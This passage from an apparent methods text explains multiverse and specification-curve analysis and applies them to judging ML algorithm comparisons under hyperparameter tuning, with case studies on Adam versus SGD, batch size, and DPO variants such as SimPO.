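Repeating a comparison with two or three search spaces shows whether the result holds under the choices that differ between them. Psychologists have developed a more systematic version of this check, in which they list every defensible way to do an analysis, run them all, and report all the results. They call the full set a multiverse, and each combination of choices a universe or a specification.

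### One study analyzed 120 ways

*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) introduced the method. Its example was a 2013 study of 275 women that reported that fertility during the menstrual cycle affected religiosity differently in single women and in women in relationships (p = 0.012). Before computing that p-value, the researchers had to decide which days of the cycle counted as fertile, how to estimate the date of the next period, whether to count women who were dating someone as single, and which women to exclude.

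Steegen et al. collected reasonable alternatives for each decision, mostly from other papers by the same researchers. They removed contradictory combinations, which left 120, and repeated the test for each. Only 7 of the 120 tests gave a p-value below 0.05.

A second study, with 502 women, had 210 combinations. For four of its five outcomes, including religiosity and voting preference, between 42% and 57% of the combinations gave a significant result. For social attitudes, the result was almost always significant when women who were dating counted as single, and never when they counted as being in a relationship. The conclusion therefore depended on how an ambiguous answer option in the questionnaire was classified. Steegen et al. point out that a clearer question would have cut the multiverse from 210 to 70.

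They also explain why preregistration (publishing the analysis plan before collecting data) doesn't solve the problem. It prevents researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing its result, but a preregistered analysis still gives the result for only one combination.

Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, proposed doing the same for hyperparameters by reporting results for all reasonable settings. Psychologists can reanalyze a single data set thousands of times with very little computation, whereas every new hyperparameter setting requires training more models.

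### The specification curve and its joint test

Steegen et al. deliberately set no threshold for calling a result robust. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, added a significance test for the whole set. Their method has three steps:

1. List the specifications that fit the theory, are statistically valid and don't duplicate one another.
2. Run them all, then plot the estimates from lowest to highest, with marks under each estimate for the choices that produced it.
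3. Test whether a curve like this one would be surprising if there were no effect at all.

They applied the method to a disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. The choices included which extreme storms to leave out, how to measure the femininity of a name and which statistical model to fit. Combining the choices gave 1,728 specifications. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more deaths, and 37 of the estimates were significant.

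To find out what to expect by chance, Simonsohn and colleagues randomly shuffled the names among the storms, which removes any real link between names and deaths but leaves the rest of the data unchanged. They did this 500 times and ran all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled data set. In 425 of the 500, at least 37 specifications were significant, so the joint p-value is 0.85.

The same procedure shows that agreement between specifications can be misleading. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 had the predicted sign, but curves as one-sided as this were fairly common in the shuffled data (p = 0.156). All the specifications use the same storms, so a chance pattern in the data pushes most of the estimates in the same direction. By contrast, in a field experiment on hiring, 85 of 90 specifications showed significantly fewer callbacks for applicants with distinctively Black names, and the joint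 test gave p < 0.002.

The joint test can be reliable even when the individual tests are not. The supplement to the published version, *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020), describes a simulation with no real effect in which each of five regressions gave a false positive more than 40% of the time, because the data violated the model's assumptions. A joint test based on resampling gave a false positive about 5% of the time.

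A small joint p-value is evidence against the hypothesis that there is no effect in any specification. It doesn't show which specifications are right or how large the effect is, and it doesn't cover specifications left out of the analysis. A large joint p-value doesn't show that the effect is zero.

### What the joint test means for two algorithms

In a comparison of algorithms, shuffling the labels A and B among the runs at each setting is the equivalent of shuffling hurricane names. The null hypothesis is that A and B have the same distribution of scores at every setting. In the invented example with five learning rates, B is significantly better at four, so most of the curve favors B. Four or more significant results in the same direction would occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 shuffles, so the joint test rejects the null hypothesis. But A still wins when both algorithms are tuned over all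 five rates.

The test is valid, but its null hypothesis has little to do with tuning. Two algorithms can perform equally well at their best settings and differ almost everywhere else, which is nearly what happened with ordinary LoRA and PiSSA on Gemma. A joint test over shared learning rates would reject the null hypothesis there too, and with enough seeds it would reject it for almost any two algorithms that respond differently to the learning rate.

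A joint test of tuned performance has to shuffle the algorithm labels between whole searches. An experimenter could run five searches per algorithm in each search space, shuffle the labels among the ten tuned scores, and recompute the difference in every space. This takes as much compute as the repeated searches described earlier, multiplied by the number of search spaces. The null hypothesis would be that the two algorithms perform alike after tuning in all the listed spaces. Rejecting it would not show which algorithm is better in which space.

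### One example, several multiverses

The share of a multiverse that A wins depends on how the experimenter defines the multiverse. Every row of the table uses the same ten average scores, except the second, which adds two hypothetical rates close to the middle one, with A leading at both.

| Multiverse (invented data) | Comparisons | A wins | Median of A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for both algorithms | 5 | 1 (20%) | −1 |
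| Same rate, with two more rates near the middle | 7 | 3 (43%) | −1 |
| Any rate for A with any rate for B | 25 | 9 (36%) | −1 |
| Both tuned over all five rates | 1 | 1 (100%) | +2 |
| Both tuned on the same grid, for every grid of three or more rates | 16 | 11 (69%) | +2 |

Trying two extra rates more than doubles A's share in the first kind of multiverse, although neither algorithm has changed. Simonsohn and colleagues exclude duplicate specifications to prevent such distortion. Duplicates are easy to recognize for a discrete choice, such as whether to exclude an outlier, but a learning rate can take any value, so someone has to decide how far apart two rates must be to count as different.

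The first three rows are about untuned performance, and the last two are about performance after tuning. A reader who sees only "A wins in 36% of the multiverse" can't tell which kind of performance the number describes. The last row comes closest to the question the Adam dispute raised, because each of its universes is a search that a researcher might have run.

### Modeling the multiverse instead of running all of it

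With several hyperparameters, nobody can train at every combination. Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, train at a limited number of settings and use a statistical model to estimate the rest. The experimenter chooses a search space and a quantity to measure at each point in it, such as the difference in accuracy between two optimizers. The procedure then runs as follows:

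1. Train at an initial set of settings spread evenly over the space.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results.
3. Use the fitted model to choose a new batch of settings, and train at those.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results are conclusive.

A Gaussian process models an unknown function by assuming that nearby settings give similar results, and it estimates how similar from the data. For an untried setting x, it gives a prediction μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which is small near tried settings and large far from them.

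Bayesian optimization often uses the same kind of model, but to find the best setting. One common rule picks the setting with the highest value of μ(x) plus a multiple of σ(x), which concentrates the trials where scores are or might be high. Bell and colleagues instead want to know the whole surface. They pick the setting that would most reduce the total uncertainty,

U = ∫ σ²(p) dp,

where the integral runs over every point p in the search space. The experimenter can calculate this reduction before training anything. Once the model's similarity settings are fixed, σ² depends on where the trials are and not on how they turn out.

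They show the difference on a support vector machine, a classifier with two main hyperparameters, which they trained to tell malignant from benign tumor samples. After 23 further trials, the optimizing rule's results suggested a single good region. With the same number of trials, the exploring rule found a long plateau, on which one hyperparameter could take any value as long as the other changed with it. Both rules found a similar best accuracy.

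A sensitivity analysis of the fitted surface estimates how much of the variation in its predictions comes from each hyperparameter alone (its main effect) and how much comes from that hyperparameter both alone and in combination with others (its total effect). To test whether two hyperparameters interact, Bell and colleagues fit one model in which the hyperparameters' effects add and another in which they can combine freely. The Bayes factor K is the probability of the data under the additive model divided by the probability of the data under the other model, so a K above 1 is evidence against an interaction and a K below 1 is evidence for one.

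### Adam and SGD at the same learning rate

Bell and colleagues applied this method to the 2017 comparison of optimizers on CIFAR-10. They trained a VGG network with SGD with momentum and with Adam, and recorded the difference in test accuracy. Their multiverse covered learning rates from 10⁻⁴ to 1 and values of Adam's epsilon from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁴. They planned to test 96 combinations of the two, in three batches of 32.

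The learning rate accounted for almost all the variation in the predicted difference, with a main effect of 0.990, and epsilon's was about zero. K was 2,635, which is strong evidence that the learning rate and epsilon don't interact. SGD with momentum did better over a wide middle range of learning rates, and Adam did better below 10⁻³ and at the highest rates, where the model's predictions were less certain. Bell and colleagues conclude that SGD with momentum often, but not always, outperforms Adam on this task, and that the choice of optimizer may matter little once the learning rate is appropriate.

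The paper gives the upper end of SGD's range as 10^(1/2), or about 3.2. This can't be right, because the highest learning rate in the search space was 1. The intended value was probably 10^(−1/2), or about 0.32, which is the upper limit of the learning rate in the paper's second study. SGD would then lead over about five-eighths of the search range on a logarithmic scale. If the search range had started at 10⁻⁵ and Adam had kept its lead at the added values, the split would have been even.

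A more serious problem is that both optimizers had the same learning rate at every point, as in the first row of the table of multiverses. With a small epsilon, Adam's steps depend little on the size of the gradient, so it usually needs a lower learning rate than SGD. The 2017 grid for Adam stopped at 0.005, and more than half of Bell and colleagues' range, on a logarithmic scale, lies above that. In much of the region where SGD wins, SGD therefore has a plausible rate while Adam has one that few people would choose for it. This design also explains part of the learning rate's large effect, since a shared rate that suits one optimizer often doesn't suit the other.

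The same runs could address the question about tuning by fitting a separate surface to each optimizer's accuracy and comparing the two peaks, even if they occur at different hyperparameter settings. The comparison would be rough, because Bell and colleagues trained only one model per point and did not concentrate the points near the peaks.

The finding about epsilon is also limited to the range Bell and colleagues searched, which stopped at 10⁻⁴. The studies that brought Adam level with SGD by tuning epsilon used values of a million or more. Bell and colleagues say that, unlike those studies, they found no significant effect, but the results don't conflict because the ranges don't overlap. They acknowledge that a much more extensive search might find modest gains from tuning epsilon.

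They also accept that the search space is itself a choice, but argue that choosing dimensions and limits is more principled than choosing single points and makes the assumptions explicit, so critics can add to them. The Adam study supports the point about explicit assumptions, since readers can see that the stated limits exclude the disputed values. But nothing in the analysis indicated that the range of epsilon was too narrow. Epsilon's estimated effect in the sensitivity analysis was near zero, which would discourage a reader from extending its range.

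### Batch size and learning rate

Their second study was about batch size. Several researchers had reported that networks trained with large batches do worse on new data, and others had found that raising the learning rate along with the batch size removes the problem. Bell and colleagues ran a single multiverse that covered a range of learning rates, batch sizes from 16 to 8,192, three network designs and three image data sets.

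Bell and colleagues discarded every run that didn't reach 99% accuracy on its own training data. In the remaining runs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, test accuracy stayed on a plateau for all three networks as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size. On their own, the learning rate and batch size had main effects of only 0.03 and 0.02. Their total effects were larger, at 0.19 and 0.15, as expected if the combination matters. They conclude that there is no consistent evidence of a penalty for large batches once the learning rate is taken into account.

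This study avoids the main weakness of the first because it doesn't force two algorithms to share a setting. It also shows how a multiverse can reconcile conflicting papers. If one group keeps the learning rate fixed as the batch size grows and another raises it, they are testing different combinations of the two settings, so both can be right.

The statistical evidence is weak, though. The Bayes factor K was 0.58, so the data were only about 1.7 times as probable with an interaction as without one. Leaving out the third data set, Tiny ImageNet, lowered K to 0.34, which favors an interaction by only about 3 to 1. Neither value is conclusive, although the procedure was supposed to continue until the Bayes factor was.

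Few runs were left to support the plateau. Of 224 trials, 9 failed to converge and 115 missed the training threshold, leaving 100. Of those, 22 were on Tiny ImageNet, where no network got more than 1% of test images right. The other 78 covered six combinations of network and data set, with about 13 runs each. Discarding the slower runs may also have hidden a real disadvantage of some settings, since a practitioner who can't reach the threshold in the available time has a worse model.

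(The paper describes the design as six batches of 32, which is 192 trials, not 224. The extra 32 may be the initial set. If the count for the Adam study leaves out the initial set in the same way, that study had 128 points and not 96.)

The two studies together took 1,138 GPU-hours and cost about $775. That is cheap for research on small image classifiers, but evaluating the same number of points would be too expensive in most experiments on large language models.

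### Which specifications are reasonable?

Every multiverse depends on a judgment about what to include. Steegen et al. call the method inherently subjective, and Simonsohn and colleagues write that only an expert, not an algorithm, can identify the valid specifications, so different experts will produce different curves. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe an example. In 2019, two researchers ran a specification-curve analysis on three data sets about teenagers and concluded that digital technology has little association with well-being. In 2022, another team analyzed the same data sets with different specifications and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being in girls.

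Gelman also helped invent multiverse analysis, and the three researchers now recommend it mainly for criticizing a study and reflecting on it. They doubt that it can settle what is true, partly because readers tend to mistake the share of specifications that give a positive result for a probability. If 80% of specifications do, readers wrongly conclude that the result is 80% likely to be positive. Following an earlier survey, the researchers call this the "illusion of probability". The share isn't a probability because the specifications aren't a random sample of anything, some are better justified than others, and many are near-copies that succeed or fail together.

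The alternative they describe is to treat any result that appears in even one justified universe as possible. Like the skeptic's rule in the previous section, this lets a single universe prevent any conclusion, so the reasons for including that universe matter a lot.

*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (Okubo, 2026) recounts a 2019 exchange between two sociologists about whether to weight specifications. One objected that counting all models equally overstates the uncertainty, and proposed weighting them by how well they fit the data. The other replied that such weights amount to choosing a model, since one model got 94% of the weight in the first sociologist's own example. Weighting hyperparameter settings by validation score has a similar effect. As more of the weight goes to the best setting, the weighted average approaches that setting's score, which measures tuned performance.

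The dispute sharpened after a 2025 study in political science ran 3.6 billion specifications and concluded that many well-known findings are not robust. The sociologist Katrin Auspurg replied that most of the specifications were unjustified, for example because they left out variables that affect both the supposed cause and the outcome. When she applied explicit rules to one of the study's topics, only 1,152 of 92,160 specifications passed, and the estimates became more stable. The original researchers answered that people disagree about which specifications are justified, and that narrowing the set can assume away the uncertainty the analysis is meant to reveal.

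Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, see two positions behind such arguments. One is that the spread of the estimates means something by itself, and the other is that an estimate must be read with the choices that produced it. They take the second position, as do most of the recent critics they cite. They add that a plot of 1,728 specifications is almost impossible to read, and propose replacing it with a decision tree that splits the estimates by the choices that change them most and omits the other choices.

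### Job training and union wages

Okubo's reanalysis of data on a job-training program shows how much the justification for each specification can matter. When Okubo pooled every combination of control variables, the program's estimated effect on annual earnings ranged from a loss of about $8,500 to a gain of about $1,700. A reader who saw only this range would conclude that nobody knows whether the program helped.

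The large negative estimates came from specifications that left out earnings from before the program. People who join such programs tend to have earned less than other workers, so leaving out earlier earnings makes the training look harmful. Okubo found no published account of how people entered the program that would justify this omission. The regression estimates from specifications that adjusted for earlier earnings were near a gain of $1,000. The benchmark from an experiment on the same program was compatible with these specifications once both measured the effect on the same group of people. It contradicted the specifications that could be justified only by ignoring earlier earnings.

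This case had an experiment to check against. In another of Okubo's examples, the effect of union membership on wages, the right choice is still disputed. There Okubo used a standard summary called the robustness ratio,

mean estimate / √(average squared standard error + variance of the estimates across specifications),

which by convention should be at least 2. For all specifications together it was 1.05, and one in five estimates was negative. Okubo then wrote down seven rival sets of assumptions about whether occupation and industry influence union membership or result from it. Six of them made it possible to estimate the effect by choosing suitable controls, and all six gave a positive, significant effect. Okubo concludes that the low ratio reflects an unresolved question about the role of occupation and industry, and that reading it as fragility is a mistake. The seventh set allowed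 no valid estimate from these data, so the finding isn't safe under every assumption.

The invented learning-rate example is similar. Each of its five results is solid, and the differences between A and B vary widely because A is much more sensitive to the learning rate. But these differences average −5.6 points with a standard deviation of about 8, so the robustness ratio is only about 0.7 in B's favor. Judged by that ratio alone, the comparison would be too fragile to support any conclusion.

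### What this means for hyperparameters

Machine learning researchers have an advantage in this dispute because they can test whether a learning rate is reasonable by training with it and looking at the validation score. A sociologist usually can't check from the data whether a control variable belongs in the model. In the invented example, A scores 60 at the highest rate and 84 at the middle one. Nobody who had tuned A would use the highest rate, so that cell is irrelevant to a claim about tuned performance, and counting it against A would repeat the mistake of the job-training multiverse. The cell does matter to a claim about people who can't tune. Experimenters therefore have to justify including a setting by reference to what they have chosen "better" to mean.

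Experimenters can't use validation scores to choose the search space in the same way, because the scores exist only for settings that someone has tried. For a claim about tuned performance, it makes more sense to vary the search choices and tune both algorithms inside every universe. An experimenter might combine two learning rate schedules, three batch sizes, a fixed or tuned epsilon, and two ranges for weight decay, which gives 24 universes. At 50 trials per algorithm in each universe, the multiverse takes 2,400 training runs.

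Some universes need no extra training. An experimenter who has stored the results of a wide grid can evaluate every smaller grid inside it by leaving out some of the results, as in the last row of the table of multiverses. With random search, the trials that fall inside a narrower range are a random search of that range. So one wide search can show whether a rival's narrower range would have reversed the result, though it doesn't test values outside the wide range.

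Running only a sample of the universes can also reduce the work. Liu, Althoff and Heer (2023) found in *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* that running about 20% of a multiverse was enough, on average, to estimate which decisions the result depends on. But multiverses in their field typically contain thousands of specifications. A fifth of 24 is about five, which is too few to separate the effects of four choices, one of which has three options.

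With so few universes, researchers should choose them deliberately. For analyses that need a lot of computing, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, recommend a small multiverse of the most important combinations. They advise preregistering it, since researchers could otherwise pick the combinations that favor the result they want. They also recommend reporting the combinations that fail to run. In a comparison of optimizers, that would include reporting the settings at which training diverged, which matters because an algorithm that often fails takes more trials to tune.

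The results are easiest to use if the experimenter breaks them down by hyperparameter choice and doesn't just report a share of wins. A reader would learn very little from "Adam wins in 14 of 24 universes." If the same 24 results showed that Adam matched SGD whenever epsilon was tuned and lost whenever it was fixed at 10⁻⁸, a reader could use the result for the case that applied to them.

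## Judging a published comparison

Readers and reviewers usually can't rerun a comparison, but they can often tell from the paper how much its conclusion depends on tuning. Six checks are useful, in this order:

1. Find out what the researchers repeated to get their error bars.
2. Find out who chose each hyperparameter value, and for which algorithm.
3. Check whether the best values lie inside the ranges the researchers tried.
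4. Compare the gap between the algorithms with what tuning usually gains on the task, and not only with seed noise.
5. If doubt remains, ask for a sweep of the losing algorithm's most sensitive hyperparameter.
6. Word the conclusion to match what the researchers varied.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares DPO with 19 of its variants, using more careful statistics than most papers do. Li fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with each method on math word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, using five seeds per method. All the methods used the same code for loading data, training and scoring, which removes a common source of unfairness. Li tested each variant against DPO with Welch's t-test and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0026.

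No variant did significantly better than DPO, and one, SimPO, did significantly worse, solving 38.2% of the test problems compared with DPO's 49.8% (p < 0.0001). In a separate comparison of five methods on a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO came first. Li advises practitioners to use plain DPO rather than its variants, but to prefer SimPO when using LoRA to fine-tune models with at least 7 billion parameters.

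### What the error bars cover

Some papers state what their error bars cover. *Selecting Hyperparameters for Tree-Boosting* (2026) says in its captions that the intervals reflect randomness in the hyperparameter selection methods, so they include luck in the search. Li's standard deviations come from runs at one fixed hyperparameter setting, so a test based on them accounts only for variation between seeds.

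It also helps to check whether changing the seed changed the results. In many of Li's original runs, it didn't. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model rather than random weights, so the seed mattered mainly through the order of the training examples. But the component that shuffles the examples has its own seed, which defaults to 0, and Li's code didn't change it. In the comparison across model sizes, DPO scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds. A significance test on such runs is meaningless because their standard deviation is zero, so any difference gives an infinite t.

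Li found the bug, disclosed it, and retrained five of the methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three working seeds each. DPO averaged 49.1% and SimPO 38.7%. Welch's t-test on those six scores gives a p-value of about 0.01 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 15 points for DPO's lead. So the difference at these settings is probably real.

The evidence on the other variants is harder to interpret. Li reports that 12 of the 20 methods ended training with identical losses on all five seeds, and attributes this to the same bug. Yet all 20 have standard deviations in accuracy, from 0.6 to 5.1 points. Identical training should give identical scores, because Li generated the answers without randomness. Li doesn't explain the spread.

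### Who chose the settings

Li didn't tune the variants, and writes that they ran at their "published default hyperparameters", as many practitioners would run them. However, the appendix gives every method the same learning rate, 0.000001, and lists β = 0.1 for both DPO and SimPO. That is unusually low for SimPO. PyTorch's documentation gives a default of 2.0 and a typical range of 2.0 to 2.5, and Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched only 2.0 and 2.5 in *Pre-DPO*.

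The appendix lists settings for the eight methods in the comparison across model sizes, so the 20-method comparison could have used different ones. But SimPO scored almost the same in both comparisons (38.2% and 38.7%), which suggests that the settings were the same.

Using one β for both methods looks fair, but β multiplies a different quantity in each. Take a pair of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Let d be the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, each summed over the answer's tokens, and let d₀ be the same difference before training. Let a be the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the losses are

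DPO: −log σ(β(d − d₀))

SimPO: −log σ(βa − γ),

where γ is a margin that SimPO adds. If both answers are 100 tokens long, a is d/100, so the same β counts for a hundred times less in SimPO.

During training, each pair's effect on the model is proportional to σ(γ − βa), which shrinks as a grows and equals one half at a = γ/β. Pan and colleagues chose β = 2.5 and γ = 1.2 for two of their four models, so the halfway point is a = 0.48, where the preferred answer's tokens are about 1.6 times as probable, on (geometric) average, as the rejected answer's. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, so the halfway point is a = 5, where the preferred answer's tokens are about 148 times as probable.

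As a rises from 0 to 1, the push weakens by 72% at the first setting but by only 4% at Li's. SimPO therefore pushed almost as hard in Li's runs on pairs that the model already ranked correctly. This could explain its poor results, but only a run with a larger β would show whether it does.

A reviewer should check a paper's appendices before concluding that the researchers did no tuning, because they often put their sweeps there. Li counts about 50 ablation runs (extra runs that change one part of the setup) but reports no hyperparameter results from them.

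### Whether the best values lie inside the range

Li tried only one value of each hyperparameter, so there is no range to check. Pan and colleagues tuned DPO and SimPO as baselines for a new version of DPO. They searched seven values of β from 0.005 to 1 for DPO, and two values of β and six of γ for SimPO. They then tried several learning rates with the best settings. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges chat answers.

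| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | Best β for DPO | Best β for SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 10.5 | 13.1 | 0.005 (lowest tried) | 2.5 (highest tried) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 24.8 | 34.7 | 0.005 (lowest tried) | 2.5 (highest tried) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruct | 36.3 | 33.8 | 0.05 | 2.5 (highest tried) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruct | 52.2 | 51.7 | 0.01 | 2.5 (highest tried) |

In all four rows, the losing method's best β was at the edge of its search range, so a wider search might have narrowed the gap or reversed it. On the base models, where SimPO won, its best β was also at an edge, so a wider search might instead have increased its lead. Mahadik and colleagues had the same problem on their main dataset, where at every model size the best β for DPO was the lowest value they tried. They describe this result as a preference within their grid rather than the true optimum.

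### What tuning usually gains

A gap between two algorithms can be many times larger than the seed noise and still be smaller than the effect of tuning. Mahadik and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with DPO and found that the best and worst settings they tried differed by about 295 Elo points, which means the best would win about 84.5% of head-to-head comparisons with the worst. DPO's improvement over the starting model was only 176 points, and the worst settings left the model worse than before.

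The gap between the worst and best settings exaggerates what a sensible experimenter would gain from tuning, and each setting had only one training seed. Still, when two DPO variants differ by much less than that gap, a reader needs to know how both were tuned.

Readers can also check a reported lead against tuned comparisons of the same two methods. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced the method of that name, reports leads over DPO of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. In Pan and colleagues' results, SimPO ranged from 9.9 points ahead of DPO to 2.5 behind. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each of several methods, including SimPO. After tuning, all of them did about as well as DPO or worse.

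None of these experiments repeated Li's setup, and a point on a chat benchmark isn't equivalent to a point on GSM8K. But the experiments and the unusual β make it plausible that uneven tuning caused much of SimPO's 11.5-point deficit.

### Gains that fixed settings can hide

Li's other main result, that no variant beat DPO, also depends on the settings. Even at those settings, the tests could have missed large improvements. One variant, ORPO, scored 53.9%, 4.1 points above DPO (p = 0.013). This difference is not significant after Bonferroni correction, but the corrected confidence interval runs from about −2 to +10 points. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference. But if both methods vary as much as DPO did, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the difference would have to be about 8 points to have an 80% chance of being detected at the corrected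 threshold.

Li also argues that tuning each variant would be unlikely to change the conclusion because none of them won. But a score at one setting doesn't show how much a method would improve at another. The original version of ORPO, for example, has no β, which is equivalent to fixing β at 1. Gorbatovski and colleagues added a β to ORPO and to a similar method, ASFT, and found that tuning it improved both. A comparison at the original setting would have underrated them, even though neither was clearly better than DPO.

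### The cheapest decisive check

In most papers the losing method is the baseline, and the hyperparameter to sweep is the learning rate.

Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, ran such a sweep. They train language models by reinforcement learning on computer-generated puzzles, and their method keeps searching for puzzles that the model solves only some of the time. On a dice-probability task, the method reached 71.8% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for SEC, the best of six baselines. They then retrained SEC and a simpler baseline at six learning rates from 0.0000005 to 0.00005. Both baselines did best, or tied for best, at the original rate of 0.000001, which was inside the tested range. Neither exceeded about 35% at any rate.

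The sweep used one seed and didn't vary the other hyperparameters, but this was enough because the gap was more than 38 points and tuning the learning rate closed only about 2 of them. The sweep doesn't cover the other four tasks, and on two of those the new method led by only about 4 points. That is roughly the size of the larger standard deviation across seeds, so a small tuning gain for a baseline could matter there. The dice comparison also equalized training steps but not training time, and the new method took 27.8 hours, compared with 18.7 for one of the baselines.

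SimPO lost in Li's comparison, and the first hyperparameter to check is β. One SimPO run at 1.5 billion parameters took 14 minutes on a single GPU, so five runs at β = 2 would take 70 minutes. If SimPO were still 10 points behind, Li's small β would no longer be a good explanation for the gap. A fuller check would try every combination of six values of β and four learning rates for both SimPO and DPO. At Li's speeds, those 48 runs would need about 14 GPU-hours of training and 4 to 24 of evaluation, compared with about 235 for the whole study.

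### Wording the conclusion

Anand (2026), *Selection Policies for Equal-Byte Mixed-Precision Quantization of Small Language Models*, is a good example of the last step. Anand wanted to shrink a language model by storing some weight matrices with fewer bits than others, and compared two genetic algorithms for choosing the number of bits. Both create new candidates by combining parts of earlier ones. Tournament selection favors the better candidates as parents, while Alternis also gives weak ones a chance. Anand repeated the whole search over 500 candidates for each of ten seeds.

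On news text, tournament selection lowered the prediction loss by 0.062 compared with using four bits everywhere (95% confidence interval 0.047 to 0.077), and Alternis lowered it by 0.010. Anand writes that a narrow interval indicates stable search behavior "for this frozen setting", not stability on another task or model family. Anand also warns that a different mutation rate or starting population could favor Alternis, and credits the result to "this tournament variant", not to tournament selection in general.

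Li's result for SimPO could be worded the same way. With a learning rate of 0.000001 and β = 0.1, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model scored about 10 to 12 percentage points lower on GSM8K after training with SimPO than with DPO. The tests support that statement but not a ranking of the tuned methods, and failing to find a better variant among the 19 isn't a good reason to avoid them all.

SimPO's first place at 7 billion parameters needs even more caution. Li reports two seeds for each method at this size, but the two gave identical results for DPO and for SimPO, and Li repeated the experiment with working seeds only on smaller models. SimPO's lead of 2 points therefore comes from effectively one run of each method. The lead also depends on how Li scored the answers. Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the expected format, while flexible scoring also accepts one found elsewhere in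 the text. In the table, SFT is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions, and IPO and KTO are two more variants of DPO.

| Method (7 billion parameters) | Strict scoring | Flexible scoring |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% |

With flexible scoring, SimPO falls to fourth of five. Li acknowledges that formatting contributed to the change in ranking, but still attributes it to model size. The learning rate is another possible cause. Li trained the largest model with LoRA at the same rate of 0.000001. The earlier experiments on LoRA variants, which used other models and data, found that the best rate for ordinary LoRA was hundreds of times higher. SFT improved the 7-billion-parameter model by only 0.6 points, so the model may have been undertrained.

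### Choosing a remedy

When a sweep isn't enough, the right remedy depends on the claim and the available compute. The table gives typical numbers of training runs per algorithm, mostly from the examples in earlier sections. The GPU-hours exclude evaluation and are based on 20 minutes per run, the time Li needed to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO.

| Remedy | Cost per algorithm | Claim it supports | Choice it leaves untested |
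|---|---|---|---|
| Five seeds at fixed settings | 5 runs (2 hours) | A at this setting beats B at that setting | Every hyperparameter value |
| Sweep of the loser's main hyperparameter | 6 runs (2 hours) | A poor value of that hyperparameter doesn't explain the gap | All the other hyperparameters |
| One fair search of 50 settings, then 30 runs | 80 runs (27 hours) | The setting found for A beats the one found for B | Whether another search would find different settings, and the search space |
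| Five searches, with six runs after each | 280 runs (93 hours) | A is better after 50 trials, with a rough margin of error | The search space and other budgets |
| Thirty searches, with one run after each | 1,530 runs (510 hours) | The same, with a smaller margin of error | The search space and other budgets |
| Tuning curve up to 50 trials | About 310 runs (103 hours) | A is better at particular budgets under random search | The search space, the data split and other search methods |
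| Agreement among 17 groups of ten trials | 170 runs (57 hours) | Small changes to the sampling distribution couldn't easily have produced the opposite conclusion | Different ranges, and any bias that all the groups share |
| Multiverse of 24 search spaces, 50 trials in each | 1,200 runs (400 hours) | The result holds, or fails, under each listed choice | Choices nobody listed, and luck within each search |
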